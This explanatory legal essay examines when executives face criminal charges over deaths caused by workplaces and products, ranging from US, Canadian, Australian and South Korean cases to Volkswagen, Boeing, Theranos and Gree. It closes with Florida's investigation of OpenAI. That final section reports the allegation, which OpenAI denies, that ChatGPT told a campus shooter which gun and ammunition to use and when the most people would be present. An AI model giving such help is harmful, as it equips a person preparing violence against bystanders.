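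The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, counted little more than a hundred prosecutions under the Occupational Safety and Health Act in its first fifty years. In 2015 the Justice Department encouraged prosecutors to look for environmental crimes and other felonies arising from the same conduct, because these carry heavier sentences than violations of the Act. State prosecutors can also charge homicide, and the best-known attempt was in Illinois.

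### Film Recovery Systems

Film Recovery Systems, a small company near Chicago, soaked used X-ray film in vats of sodium cyanide to recover the silver. Stefan Golab, a Polish immigrant who worked at the vats, died in February 1983 after breathing cyanide fumes. Many of his colleagues spoke little English, and witnesses said that workers were often sick from the fumes but did not know they were handling cyanide.

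In 1985 Judge Ronald Banks convicted president Steven O'Neil, plant manager Charles Kirschbaum and foreman Daniel Rodriguez of murder and sentenced each to 25 years. Under Illinois law, a killing was murder if the accused knew that his act created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm. Banks also convicted the men of reckless conduct for endangering other workers.

An appeals court reversed all the convictions in 1990 because it thought the two sets of verdicts contradicted each other. Both sets rested on how the men ran the plant, and the court reasoned that the men could not have known that death or serious harm was strongly probable and also have merely disregarded a risk of it. The verdicts would not have conflicted under the Model Penal Code, because proof of knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness.

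The court ordered a new trial, but in 1993 the three men pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. O'Neil received three years in prison, Kirschbaum two years, and Rodriguez probation. The pleas support the conclusion that a company president can go to prison for manslaughter when he runs a small plant and knows what is in the vats, but the case is weak authority for calling such a death murder.

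### Upper Big Branch

Don Blankenship was much further from the danger, as chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned dozens of coal mines. On 5 April 2010, burning methane set off a coal-dust explosion in its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, killing 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for hundreds of safety violations in the previous two years.

Blankenship supervised the mines closely for a man in his position. He received production figures from Upper Big Branch every half hour and regular reports of safety violations. In a 2005 memo, he told managers of Massey's underground mines to "run coal" and ignore requests to do anything else, such as construction work. A week later he wrote that nobody should think he considered safety secondary. In a 2009 note, he told the manager responsible for Upper Big Branch to run coal and worry about ventilation later. The note is much more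 useful to a prosecutor than the memo because it concerned the mine that exploded and named a safety system he was willing to postpone.

Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to break mine-safety standards and obstruct inspectors, and of lying after the explosion to investors and the financial regulator about Massey's safety record. They did not charge him with causing the deaths. He faced up to 30 years in prison. In December 2015 a jury convicted him only of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the felonies. Judge Irene Berger imposed the maximum of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

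On appeal, Blankenship argued that the jury instructions had defined wilfulness too broadly. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017, holding that reckless disregard of whether violations would occur was enough. That makes it easier to convict an executive who tolerates violations without ordering any particular one. Unlike the general workplace offence, federal mining law also expressly covers directors and officers who knowingly authorise a corporation's violation.

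Several of Blankenship's subordinates went to prison for longer than he did. Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, got 21 months, and Hughie Stover, its security chief, got three years. David Hughart, who ran another group of Massey mines, got three and a half years. All three committed felonies that involved deceiving or obstructing the authorities, such as warning miners underground that inspectors were coming. As in the food and drug cases, the heavier sentences followed proof of deception, and the jury acquitted Blankenship of the deception charges.

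### Canada after Westray

Canada changed its criminal law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in May 1992. Prosecutors charged two managers with manslaughter but dropped the case in 1998, after problems over evidence they had not disclosed.

Canadian amendments that took effect in 2004 require everyone who directs another person's work, or has the authority to do so, to take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm to that person "or any other person" arising from the work. This duty was missing in Buell's example of Albert, the absent head of the chemical company. Breaching it is not in itself a crime. To convict, prosecutors must also show wanton or reckless disregard for people's lives or safety, which Canadian courts treat as a marked and substantial departure from reasonable conduct. If someone dies, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

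"Any other person" might include a customer injured by a badly assembled heater. But the duty concerns harm from the way people work, so it fits careless assembly better than bad design.

The leading case involved Metron Construction, which was repairing balconies on a Toronto apartment building. On Christmas Eve 2009, six workers boarded a hanging platform that had only two safety lines. The platform broke apart and five of them fell. Four died, including the site supervisor. The project manager, Vadim Kazenelson, had seen that there were too few lines but let the work continue. In 2015 a judge convicted him of criminal negligence, and he received three and a half years in prison.

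Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence based on the conduct of the supervisor who had died, and an appeals court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000. Prosecutors withdrew the criminal charges against its president, Joel Swartz, who pleaded guilty to breaches of provincial safety law and paid a $90,000 fine. Although the company was small and the law was written to reach people with authority, the prison sentence went not to Swartz but to Kazenelson, the manager at the site, who had stood at the platform and known about the lines.

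### Australia's duty to find out

Australia deals more directly with executives who do not know what is happening. All its states and territories except Victoria have adopted a model safety law that requires company officers to exercise due diligence. Officers must learn about the hazards of the business, provide the people and equipment to control them, and check that these resources are used. They must also set up a way to receive incident reports and respond to them promptly.

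An officer can commit this offence even if nobody has been hurt. The duty is the officer's own and, unlike liability under section 37 of the British Act, does not depend on an offence by the company. Helen's monthly report had no line for fires. If the fires endangered people at work, she could be guilty just because she had no system for hearing about them. The model law also imposes duties on makers of machinery and substances for workplaces, so it already works as a product-safety law for goods such as forklifts. Prison is mainly for recklessness, and officers who were merely careless face fines.

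Australian states and territories have created their own offences of industrial manslaughter, beginning with the Australian Capital Territory in 2004 and Queensland in 2017. In Queensland, a senior officer whose negligence causes a worker's death faces up to 20 years in prison. The first Queensland company convicted, Brisbane Auto Recycling, was fined A$3 million in 2020 after an unlicensed driver reversed a forklift into a worker. Its two directors received ten-month suspended sentences for recklessness, a lesser offence.

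Jeffrey Owen, the first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland, owned a small electrical repair business. He was using a forklift to move a generator, which fell and killed a friend who was helping him. In 2022 he was sentenced to five years in prison, of which he had to serve 18 months. Owen caused the death directly, so an ordinary manslaughter charge might have worked too, and his case is of little help in predicting how the offence would apply to the chairman of a mining company.

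### South Korea's law for the people at the top

South Korea passed its Serious Accidents Punishment Act in 2021 to punish the people who control a company's money. A lawyer quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* said that courts had been punishing plant managers while chief executives in Seoul neglected safety spending. The Act took effect in January 2022, and two years later for most businesses with fewer than 50 employees. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a company must normally count its staff at all sites together, so a large company is not exempt when a worker dies at one of its small factories.

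The Act applies to a "responsible managing officer", meaning someone who represents and runs the whole business or has comparable responsibility for safety. The officer must set up a safety system with enough staff and money, and must act to prevent repeat accidents. If a breach leads to a death, the officer faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), according to KLRI's English translation, *SERIOUS ACCIDENTS PUNISHMENT ACT* (2021). The company can be fined up to 5 billion won unless it took proper care to prevent the breach.

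The same penalties apply when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or management kills a member of the public. The implementing decree, in 법제처's *중대재해처벌법* (2025), requires executives to provide staff and money to look for hazards and respond to warning signs, and to review these arrangements at least every six months. For certain listed products, they must also arrange regular inspections and a procedure for acting on reports of danger. Most companies must keep written records of these measures for five years, which prosecutors could use to check an executive's account.

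These provisions come close to the mandatory reporting that would have changed Helen's position. Prosecutors must still prove that the product caused the death, which was the problem in the humidifier cases. The Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which clearly includes a heater but may not include software supplied on its own. No executive is known to have been convicted under the product provisions.

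| Law | Who can be convicted | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety law | The employer, usually a company | Wilful violation of a safety standard that caused an employee's death | Six months for a first offence |
| Canadian Criminal Code | Anyone who directs others' work | Wanton or reckless disregard for safety that caused a death | Life |
| Queensland industrial manslaughter | An employer or senior officer | Negligence that caused a death at work | 20 years |
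| South Korean Act | The responsible managing officer | Breach of a duty to organise safety, leading to a death | None stated in the Act; the minimum is one year |

### The Aricell fire

Aricell made lithium batteries in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. On 24 June 2024 batteries exploded in a second-floor room where workers were inspecting and packing them. The fire killed 23 people, 18 of them foreigners. *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports that prosecutors found three earlier battery explosions at Aricell in 2021 and 2022. Another battery exploded two days before the fire, but staff still moved batteries made at the same time into the packing room and piled them up without testing them.

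A district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son Park Joong-un, a senior manager, to 15 years each. In April 2026 an appeals court cut the father's term to four years and the son's to seven. Jung (2026) reported in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* that the court cleared the son of charges over emergency exits because the regulations required an exit for each building, not each floor. The judges also took account of settlements with the bereaved families.

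The appeals court still found that the father had broken his duties under the Act by not providing a suitable procedure for finding hazards, a budget for preventing accidents or a manual for dealing with explosions. However, it did not accept that his failure to set standards for evaluating safety managers had caused the deaths. Prosecutors therefore have to connect each missing safeguard to the accident and cannot rely on an executive's generally poor safety record.

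The Supreme Court upheld both sentences on 20 October 2026. Park Soon-kwan had argued that he was not the responsible managing officer. The judges answered that real authority matters more than title, and looked for the person with the final say over staff, organisation and budget. A chief safety officer can take over the managing officer's duty, but only with comparable authority and the final say within an allotted budget. Aricell had no such officer, so the duty stayed with Park.

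The company also pointed to its written rules for assessing risks. The court replied that these did not specifically address the danger of lithium exploding, and that Aricell had carried out no assessment since 2023. General safety rules therefore give an executive little protection if nobody has applied them to the factory's product.

The son's longer sentence fits the pattern at Massey and Metron. He was responsible for the site and was convicted of negligently causing the deaths, while his father was convicted mainly of failing to organise safety. Four years is still far more than most executives have received under the Act.

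### Small firms and large ones

Critics of the Korean Act complain that it punishes the owners of small firms and spares the heads of large ones. Early figures partly supported them. Of the first 22 companies convicted, up to August 2024, 12 had fewer than 50 employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of the Convictions Under the Serious Accident Punishment Act*. The Act did not yet cover most firms of that size, but it covered these 12 because they were working on large construction projects. Only three of the 22 hired one of the country's ten biggest law firms. The largest company convicted had about 2,400 employees.

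These numbers cannot show that courts favour large firms, because they leave out how many fatal accidents happened at firms of each size. Large firms may have fewer deaths per worker because they spend more on safety. Their cases may also take longer to reach a verdict. The chairman of Sampyo Industries waited four years for a verdict over a quarry collapse that happened two days after the Act took effect.

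Later cases contradict the claim in its simple form. In November 2026 a court convicted Kim Cheol-hee, the former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel. Five workers had died at the company's Gunsan plant since the Act took effect. *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (김, 2026) reported that he and the plant's former manager each received two-year sentences, suspended for three years. The labour ministry's latest list of workplaces with final convictions includes a smelter owned by Young Poong, a major zinc producer, according to Newspim's *중대재해 사업장 37곳 공표…일광폴리머·영풍 석포제련소 포함* (2026).

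Managing officers rarely go to prison, whatever the size of their firm. By June 2026, courts had reached final judgments on 85 responsible managing officers, sending three to prison and giving 77 suspended sentences. *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026) reports these ministry figures, along with court figures showing that trial judges suspended 98 of the 107 prison terms they imposed. The average company fine was 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum. A sentencing commission has considered a normal range of 18 months to four years for fatal accidents, with up to 15 years in the worst cases, but has set no date for adopting it.

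Rank within a large firm seems to matter more than the firm's size. A court acquitted Sampyo's chairman, Jeong Do-won, in February 2026. Prosecutors said he had approved a dangerous digging method to increase output, but the court found too little evidence of this. Sampyo had a separate chief executive with his own safety staff and budget, and there was no evidence that Jeong had interfered enough to stop the chief executive from doing his job. Prosecutors have appealed.

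Courts have also acquitted chief executives because responsibility lay with people below them. In December 2025 a court acquitted the head of a construction company because its chief safety officer was the responsible managing officer. Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026) describes this as the first ruling of its kind. 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) reports that the chief executive of an air-cargo company in Incheon was acquitted over a mechanic's death, while the safety manager and a team leader received suspended sentences.

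Some of these acquittals may be right, since a chief executive who gives a safety officer real power and money has delegated properly. The Aricell test should make it harder for executives to avoid liability by appointing a safety officer in name only, because courts now have to ask who could actually spend the money. It is less clear how the test will apply to a chairman like Jeong, who leaves the budget to a chief executive but can replace that executive if output falls.

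## Why are technology executives more often charged with deception than with causing harm?

South Korean prosecutors charged the head of Aricell over the deaths of 23 people. American prosecutors rarely charge executives for the harm a car, aircraft or medical device causes. If they charge an executive at all, it is usually for lying about the product or hiding its faults. The table shows the charges against individuals over six well-known products. The Volkswagen row includes German cases.

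| Product | Harm | Charges against individuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesel cars | Illegal air pollution | Fraud, conspiracy and breaking clean-air law | Prison sentences in both countries; the main German verdict is under appeal |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths in two crashes | Wire fraud, against one pilot | Acquitted |
| Theranos blood tests | Wrong results for patients | Defrauding investors and patients | Elizabeth Holmes convicted over investors only |
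| General Motors ignition switch | 124 deaths | None | The company paid $900 million |
| Uber test car | One death | Negligent homicide, against the safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Gree dehumidifiers | More than 450 fires, with four deaths linked to them | Conspiracy, failure to report and wire fraud | Two executives convicted, but not of wire fraud |

In these six famous cases, prosecutors accused only one person of killing anyone, an employee sitting in a test car. The cases are not a random sample.

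### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*. The software detected official tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars gave off 30 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed.

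Oliver Schmidt ran Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in the United States. He learned of the software only in the summer of 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. That August, on management's instructions, he met American regulators twice to seek approval for more diesel cars, without telling them why the emissions were so high. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and in December 2017 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and a $400,000 penalty.

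James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software and worked on the cheating for years, was sentenced to 40 months in prison. A manager who had concealed the cheating for one summer got a longer sentence, partly because Liang had cooperated with investigators.

A court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025 after a trial of almost four years. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. The four regard themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, so the verdict is not final.

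Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, was originally a defendant in the same trial. The court separated his case because of his health and has since provisionally discontinued it because he is unfit to stand trial, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. He has denied any criminal responsibility.

The last of five large Volkswagen diesel trials in Braunschweig opened on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the software and failing in their duty to stop the cars being made and sold. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*.

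### Why a false statement is easier to prove

Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software probably killed people. In 2015, Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues estimated that the extra pollution from the cars sold in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths. Nobody could identify the victims, so prosecutors could not bring a homicide charge. To prove fraud, they needed to show only that buyers had paid for clean cars and that a manager knew the cars were dirty.

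A homicide charge is difficult even when the victims are identified, because prosecutors must also show that the risk was unjustifiable. In the GM case, jurors would have had to decide how reliable an ignition switch must be. Prosecutors instead accused the company of hiding the defect from regulators and denying it in emails to customers, according to Prison Legal News. Jurors can check a denial against the company's own emails without deciding how safe a cheap car should be.

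The division of work between federal and county prosecutors in the United States adds to the imbalance. Federal prosecutors have the staff to search millions of company documents but no general homicide law they can use for deaths caused by products. County prosecutors can charge homicide but often lack the money to pursue the case, as in the Ford Pinto trial. By contrast, prosecutors in Italy charged senior executives with causing deaths at ThyssenKrupp, and prosecutors in South Korea charged senior executives with causing deaths from humidifier disinfectants.

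Deception can be the easier charge in those legal systems too. Jean-Claude Mas, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that regulators had not approved. In 2013, a court sentenced him to four years in prison for aggravated fraud. A separate investigation into injuries was unfinished when he died in 2019.

Prosecutors cannot always find an individual to charge with deception either, as the GM case shows. The company admitted misleading regulators and customers, accepted an outside monitor and avoided a conviction by meeting the terms of its agreement with prosecutors. ABI's *Federal Judge Slams "Shocking" DOJ Deal with GM over Safety Defect* reported that Emmet Sullivan, a federal judge in Washington, called the agreement "a shocking example of potentially culpable individuals not being criminally charged" in an opinion on an unrelated bribery case. He had not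 tried the GM case, so his remark is a criticism of the policy, not a finding that any employee was guilty.

### Boeing and Theranos

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. The only person prosecutors charged was Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. They accused him of hiding a change to MCAS from the Federal Aviation Administration, and alleged that the pilots' manuals did not mention the system as a result. They charged nobody for letting the software depend on one sensor.

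In 2016 Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors saw this as evidence that he knew about the change and then concealed it. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. Forkner's acquittal shows that deception is hard to prove when the speaker may not have known his statement was false, as can happen when a company divides work as Boeing did and the person who talks to the regulator may know less than the engineers.

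Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. In that agreement, prosecutors stated that senior management had not facilitated the deception. They later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but they settled again in 2025 for a package worth $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. The civil claim against Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, also concerned deception. He paid $1 million in 2022 to settle allegations that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

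Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. But its own machine could perform only a few, often unreliably, and the company ran most tests on other manufacturers' equipment. Prosecutors charged its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with defrauding investors and patients. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on four concerning patients, and could not agree on three more investor counts. She was sentenced to 11 years and three months in prison.

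The patients had arguably suffered the more serious wrong. One testified that a Theranos test had wrongly indicated a miscarriage. But Holmes had made her claims to investors in person, and she admitted adding the drug company Pfizer's logo to a report that Pfizer had not written. She had not dealt directly with the patients. Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, had overseen the laboratory, and another jury later convicted him of defrauding patients as well as investors. The difference between the verdicts suggests that jurors will convict an executive of deceiving patients if he or she was involved closely enough in the testing.

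The charges involving patients were also fraud charges. Prosecutors did not accuse Holmes or Balwani of injuring anyone, and if Holmes had been convicted on those counts, it would have been for taking patients' money under false pretences.

### The driver in the Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on a safety driver to step in. Prosecutors said the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program.

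The local county attorney had a possible conflict of interest because his office had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so a neighbouring county's attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In March 2019 Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further explanation, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). Her letter did not discuss individual executives.

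Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer answered that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in the car.

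The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave each side some support. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers weakly and failing to guard adequately against their complacency. Uber could have foreseen that people paid to monitor a self-driving car would stop paying attention. Five days before the crash, one of its managers had warned executives by email that the test cars were having too many accidents. An executive who read that email and left one distracted person as the only safeguard might have been reckless. But prosecutors would have had to prove what that executive understood about the risk, whereas a camera had filmed Vasquez looking down.

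One Uber executive was convicted in those years, but for crimes unrelated to the crash. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million users and drivers, and Joe Sullivan, the head of security, hid the theft from a federal regulator that was already investigating the company. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and covering up the hackers' crime. He too got three years' probation.

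### Gree and the duty to report

Fraud normally requires a false or misleading statement, so an executive who says nothing about a defect may not be guilty of it. Congress partly closed this gap for household goods. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously dangerous defect. The duty also applies to directors, officers and agents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*. Knowingly and wilfully failing to report is punishable by up to five years in prison. Until 2008 the maximum was one year, and it applied only if the commission had first notified the offender of the violation.

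Charley Loh and Simon Chu part-owned and ran two California companies that imported dehumidifiers from Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. By July 2012, Loh knew that some of the dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire, and he warned that they should be recalled. He and Chu sent colleagues the Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall handbook and discussed whether they could go to prison for keeping quiet. At a meeting with Gree's representatives that September, they agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024).

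Their lawyer then told them they had to report. They kept selling the machines, with false certificates that the plastic met a fire-safety standard. From January to April 2013 alone, their companies sold 285,596 dehumidifiers. When they finally reported in March and April, they left out the defects and called the product "safe for use as intended". Gree's dehumidifiers were recalled that September. Loh and Chu collected more than $6 million in bonuses.

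In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the commission, but not of wire fraud. They were the first executives convicted of failing to report. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. Both appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

The sentencing papers show how much more weight federal law gives to money than to danger. Judges start from guidelines that score each offence. Probation officers gave Loh 6 points to begin with, 20 for the financial loss, 2 because much of the scheme took place abroad and 2 for consciously risking death or serious injury. The total of 30 means 97 to 121 months in prison for a first offender. Removing the points for risking lives would have lowered the range to 78 to 97 months, while removing the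 points for financial loss would have lowered it to 15 to 21. The second range would have been lower still if the guidelines did not set a minimum score for consciously risking lives.

Prosecutors did not need to link that loss to any fire. They argued that an illegal dehumidifier is worth nothing to its buyer. They counted only a fifth of the machines sold in those four months, at the lowest retail price of $170. The total was $9,710,264, just over the $9.5 million needed for the 20 points. A manslaughter prosecutor would have had to show that a particular machine caused a particular death and that an earlier report would have prevented it. Many of the machines that burned had been bought before the September meeting.

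The guidelines were not binding, and Fischer departed from them, rejecting both the ten years prosecutors wanted and the probation the defence wanted. Loh's lawyer complained of a "two-tiered system", because Gree had pressed for the delay and its Chinese executives faced no charges. A prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025).

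### Other laws against silence

Three other measures, one of them still only a proposal, also punish people who conceal a danger.

| Measure | Who can be convicted | What is punished | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal car-safety law | Anyone who misleads the regulator | False or withheld information about defects that have killed or seriously injured someone | 15 years |
| California Penal Code section 387 | Companies, and managers responsible for safety | Not reporting a serious hidden danger within 15 days, or at once if the risk is imminent | Three years |
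| Hide No Harm Act (proposed) | Companies and responsible corporate officers | Not reporting a serious danger within 24 hours and then warning those affected | Five years |

The 15-year car-safety offence is narrow. It dates from 2000, after tyre failures on Ford Explorers had caused many deaths. Prosecutors must prove that the accused specifically intended to mislead the regulator, and people who correct a false report within a reasonable time can escape punishment if they did not know the report would lead to death or serious injury. A car maker must separately tell the regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but the usual penalty for missing that deadline is a civil fine. Prosecutors did not use the 15-year offence against GM or against Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, which admitted in 2024 to giving the regulator a false report about a car that dragged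 a pedestrian. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and no executive faced charges.

Section 387, which California passed in 1990, is broader and covers services and intangible goods as well as physical products. A manager counts as knowing of a danger if he or she has information that would convince a reasonable person of it. An executive who has read reports of burning heaters therefore cannot avoid liability by claiming to have concluded that the heaters were safe. The manager must inform the regulator and warn employees in writing, but the section does not require a warning to customers. Prosecutors have rarely used it.

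Senator Richard Blumenthal first introduced the Hide No Harm Act in 2014, during the GM scandal. It would extend a similar duty nationwide and also require warnings to the public, but Congress has never passed it. If it had been in force in 2012, it could have helped prosecutors charge a GM manager who knew that the switch was dangerous and stayed silent, though it would not have helped against executives whom nobody had told about the danger.

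### The case for and against reporting crimes

A reporting duty gives executives a rule they can follow. They may not know whether a jury would call a risk unjustifiable, but they can find out whether the company has sent a report. Prosecutors can compare the date the executive received the information with the date of the report, and they don't have to prove that anyone was injured. The regulator also gets a chance to act before more people are hurt. If Loh and Chu had reported in September 2012, a recall might have kept most of those 285,596 dehumidifiers out of people's homes.

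The duty to report is less clear when the evidence is ambiguous, because the Consumer Product Safety Act does not specify how many scorched plugs "reasonably support" the conclusion that a heater is dangerous. Loh and Chu were easy to convict because they had discussed the duty, the recall and their own criminal liability in writing. An honest executive with two conflicting test reports has a harder decision. The safest course is to report everything, but that can overwhelm a small agency with trivial complaints. The duty also gives executives another reason to avoid learning about problems.

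A report also doesn't protect anyone if the regulator does nothing with it. In 2007 and 2010, the American car-safety regulator looked at airbag failures in GM's cars and decided not to open a formal investigation. GM had withheld important facts, but the regulator already had reports of crashes in which the airbags didn't open.

The most serious weakness of a reporting crime is that it does not punish executives who report a danger but keep selling the product. Ruth, the heater executive who reads her engineers' warning, could send it to the regulator the same day and go on selling the heater without committing a reporting offence. Unless the regulator ordered her to stop, prosecutors would have to use a law against endangering people, or wait for a fatal fire and charge manslaughter. At trial, her report would prove that she knew of the danger, but her lawyers would cite it as evidence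 that she had behaved responsibly.

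## Could the executives of an AI company be charged under present law?

As far as public records show, no American prosecutor has charged an executive of an AI company over a death or injury that its system helped cause. Florida has come closest. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

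### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six on Florida State University's campus. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the most people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

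Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty of that crime. In the Florida Attorney General's Office announcement *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But a person who gave Ikner the same answers would be guilty only if they meant to help with a shooting. No court can convict ChatGPT, because it is not a person, and a company normally becomes guilty through someone who works for it. The announcement does not mention any employee who read Ikner's messages before the shooting.

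Uthmeier's office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for charts of the company's executives, directors and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The charts could help prosecutors find out who approved the policies, but the request does not mean they suspect a particular executive. When Uthmeier announced the investigation, he said he was considering charges against the corporation, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

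OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). She added that the company had volunteered information to the police.

In June Uthmeier also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and deceiving the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In late September he asked the judge in that suit to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). The criminal investigation was still open that month, and Uthmeier also wanted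 new laws (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, 2026). Nobody has reported criminal charges against OpenAI or Altman.

### Why knowing about misuse is not enough

An accomplice must help with a crime and intend it to succeed. Under federal law, someone who takes an active part in a crime, knowing all the facts that make it one, has that intent. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this rule in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), in which a buyer ran off with marijuana and one of the sellers fired at him. Prosecutors said that Justus Rosemond had either fired the gun or helped the person who did. The Court held that he could be guilty of helping only if he knew about the gun early enough to walk away.

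The Court left open the case of a shopkeeper who sells a criminal a gun "knowing but not caring" how he will use it. An AI company's executives usually know less than that shopkeeper, because they can be sure that some of their millions of users are planning crimes but don't know which ones.

Two later civil cases suggest that such general knowledge is not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The companies knew that the group used their services, and their software recommended the group's posts to users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies offered the same services to everyone and had no special connection with the attack. As Just Security notes, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

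In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the suit. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and the Court did not consider the makers' failure to police their dealers enough.

Both cases applied principles from the criminal law of aiding and abetting, so they would help an AI executive, but they do not settle the matter. Unlike a post recommended to many people, a chatbot's answer goes to one user and responds to what that user has just typed. The Court said in *Taamneh* that more direct help can make up for weaker evidence of intent, and a prosecutor could argue that step-by-step advice to someone who has announced a murder is very direct help. The prosecutor would still have to show that a human being had the required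 intent, even though the software gave the help.

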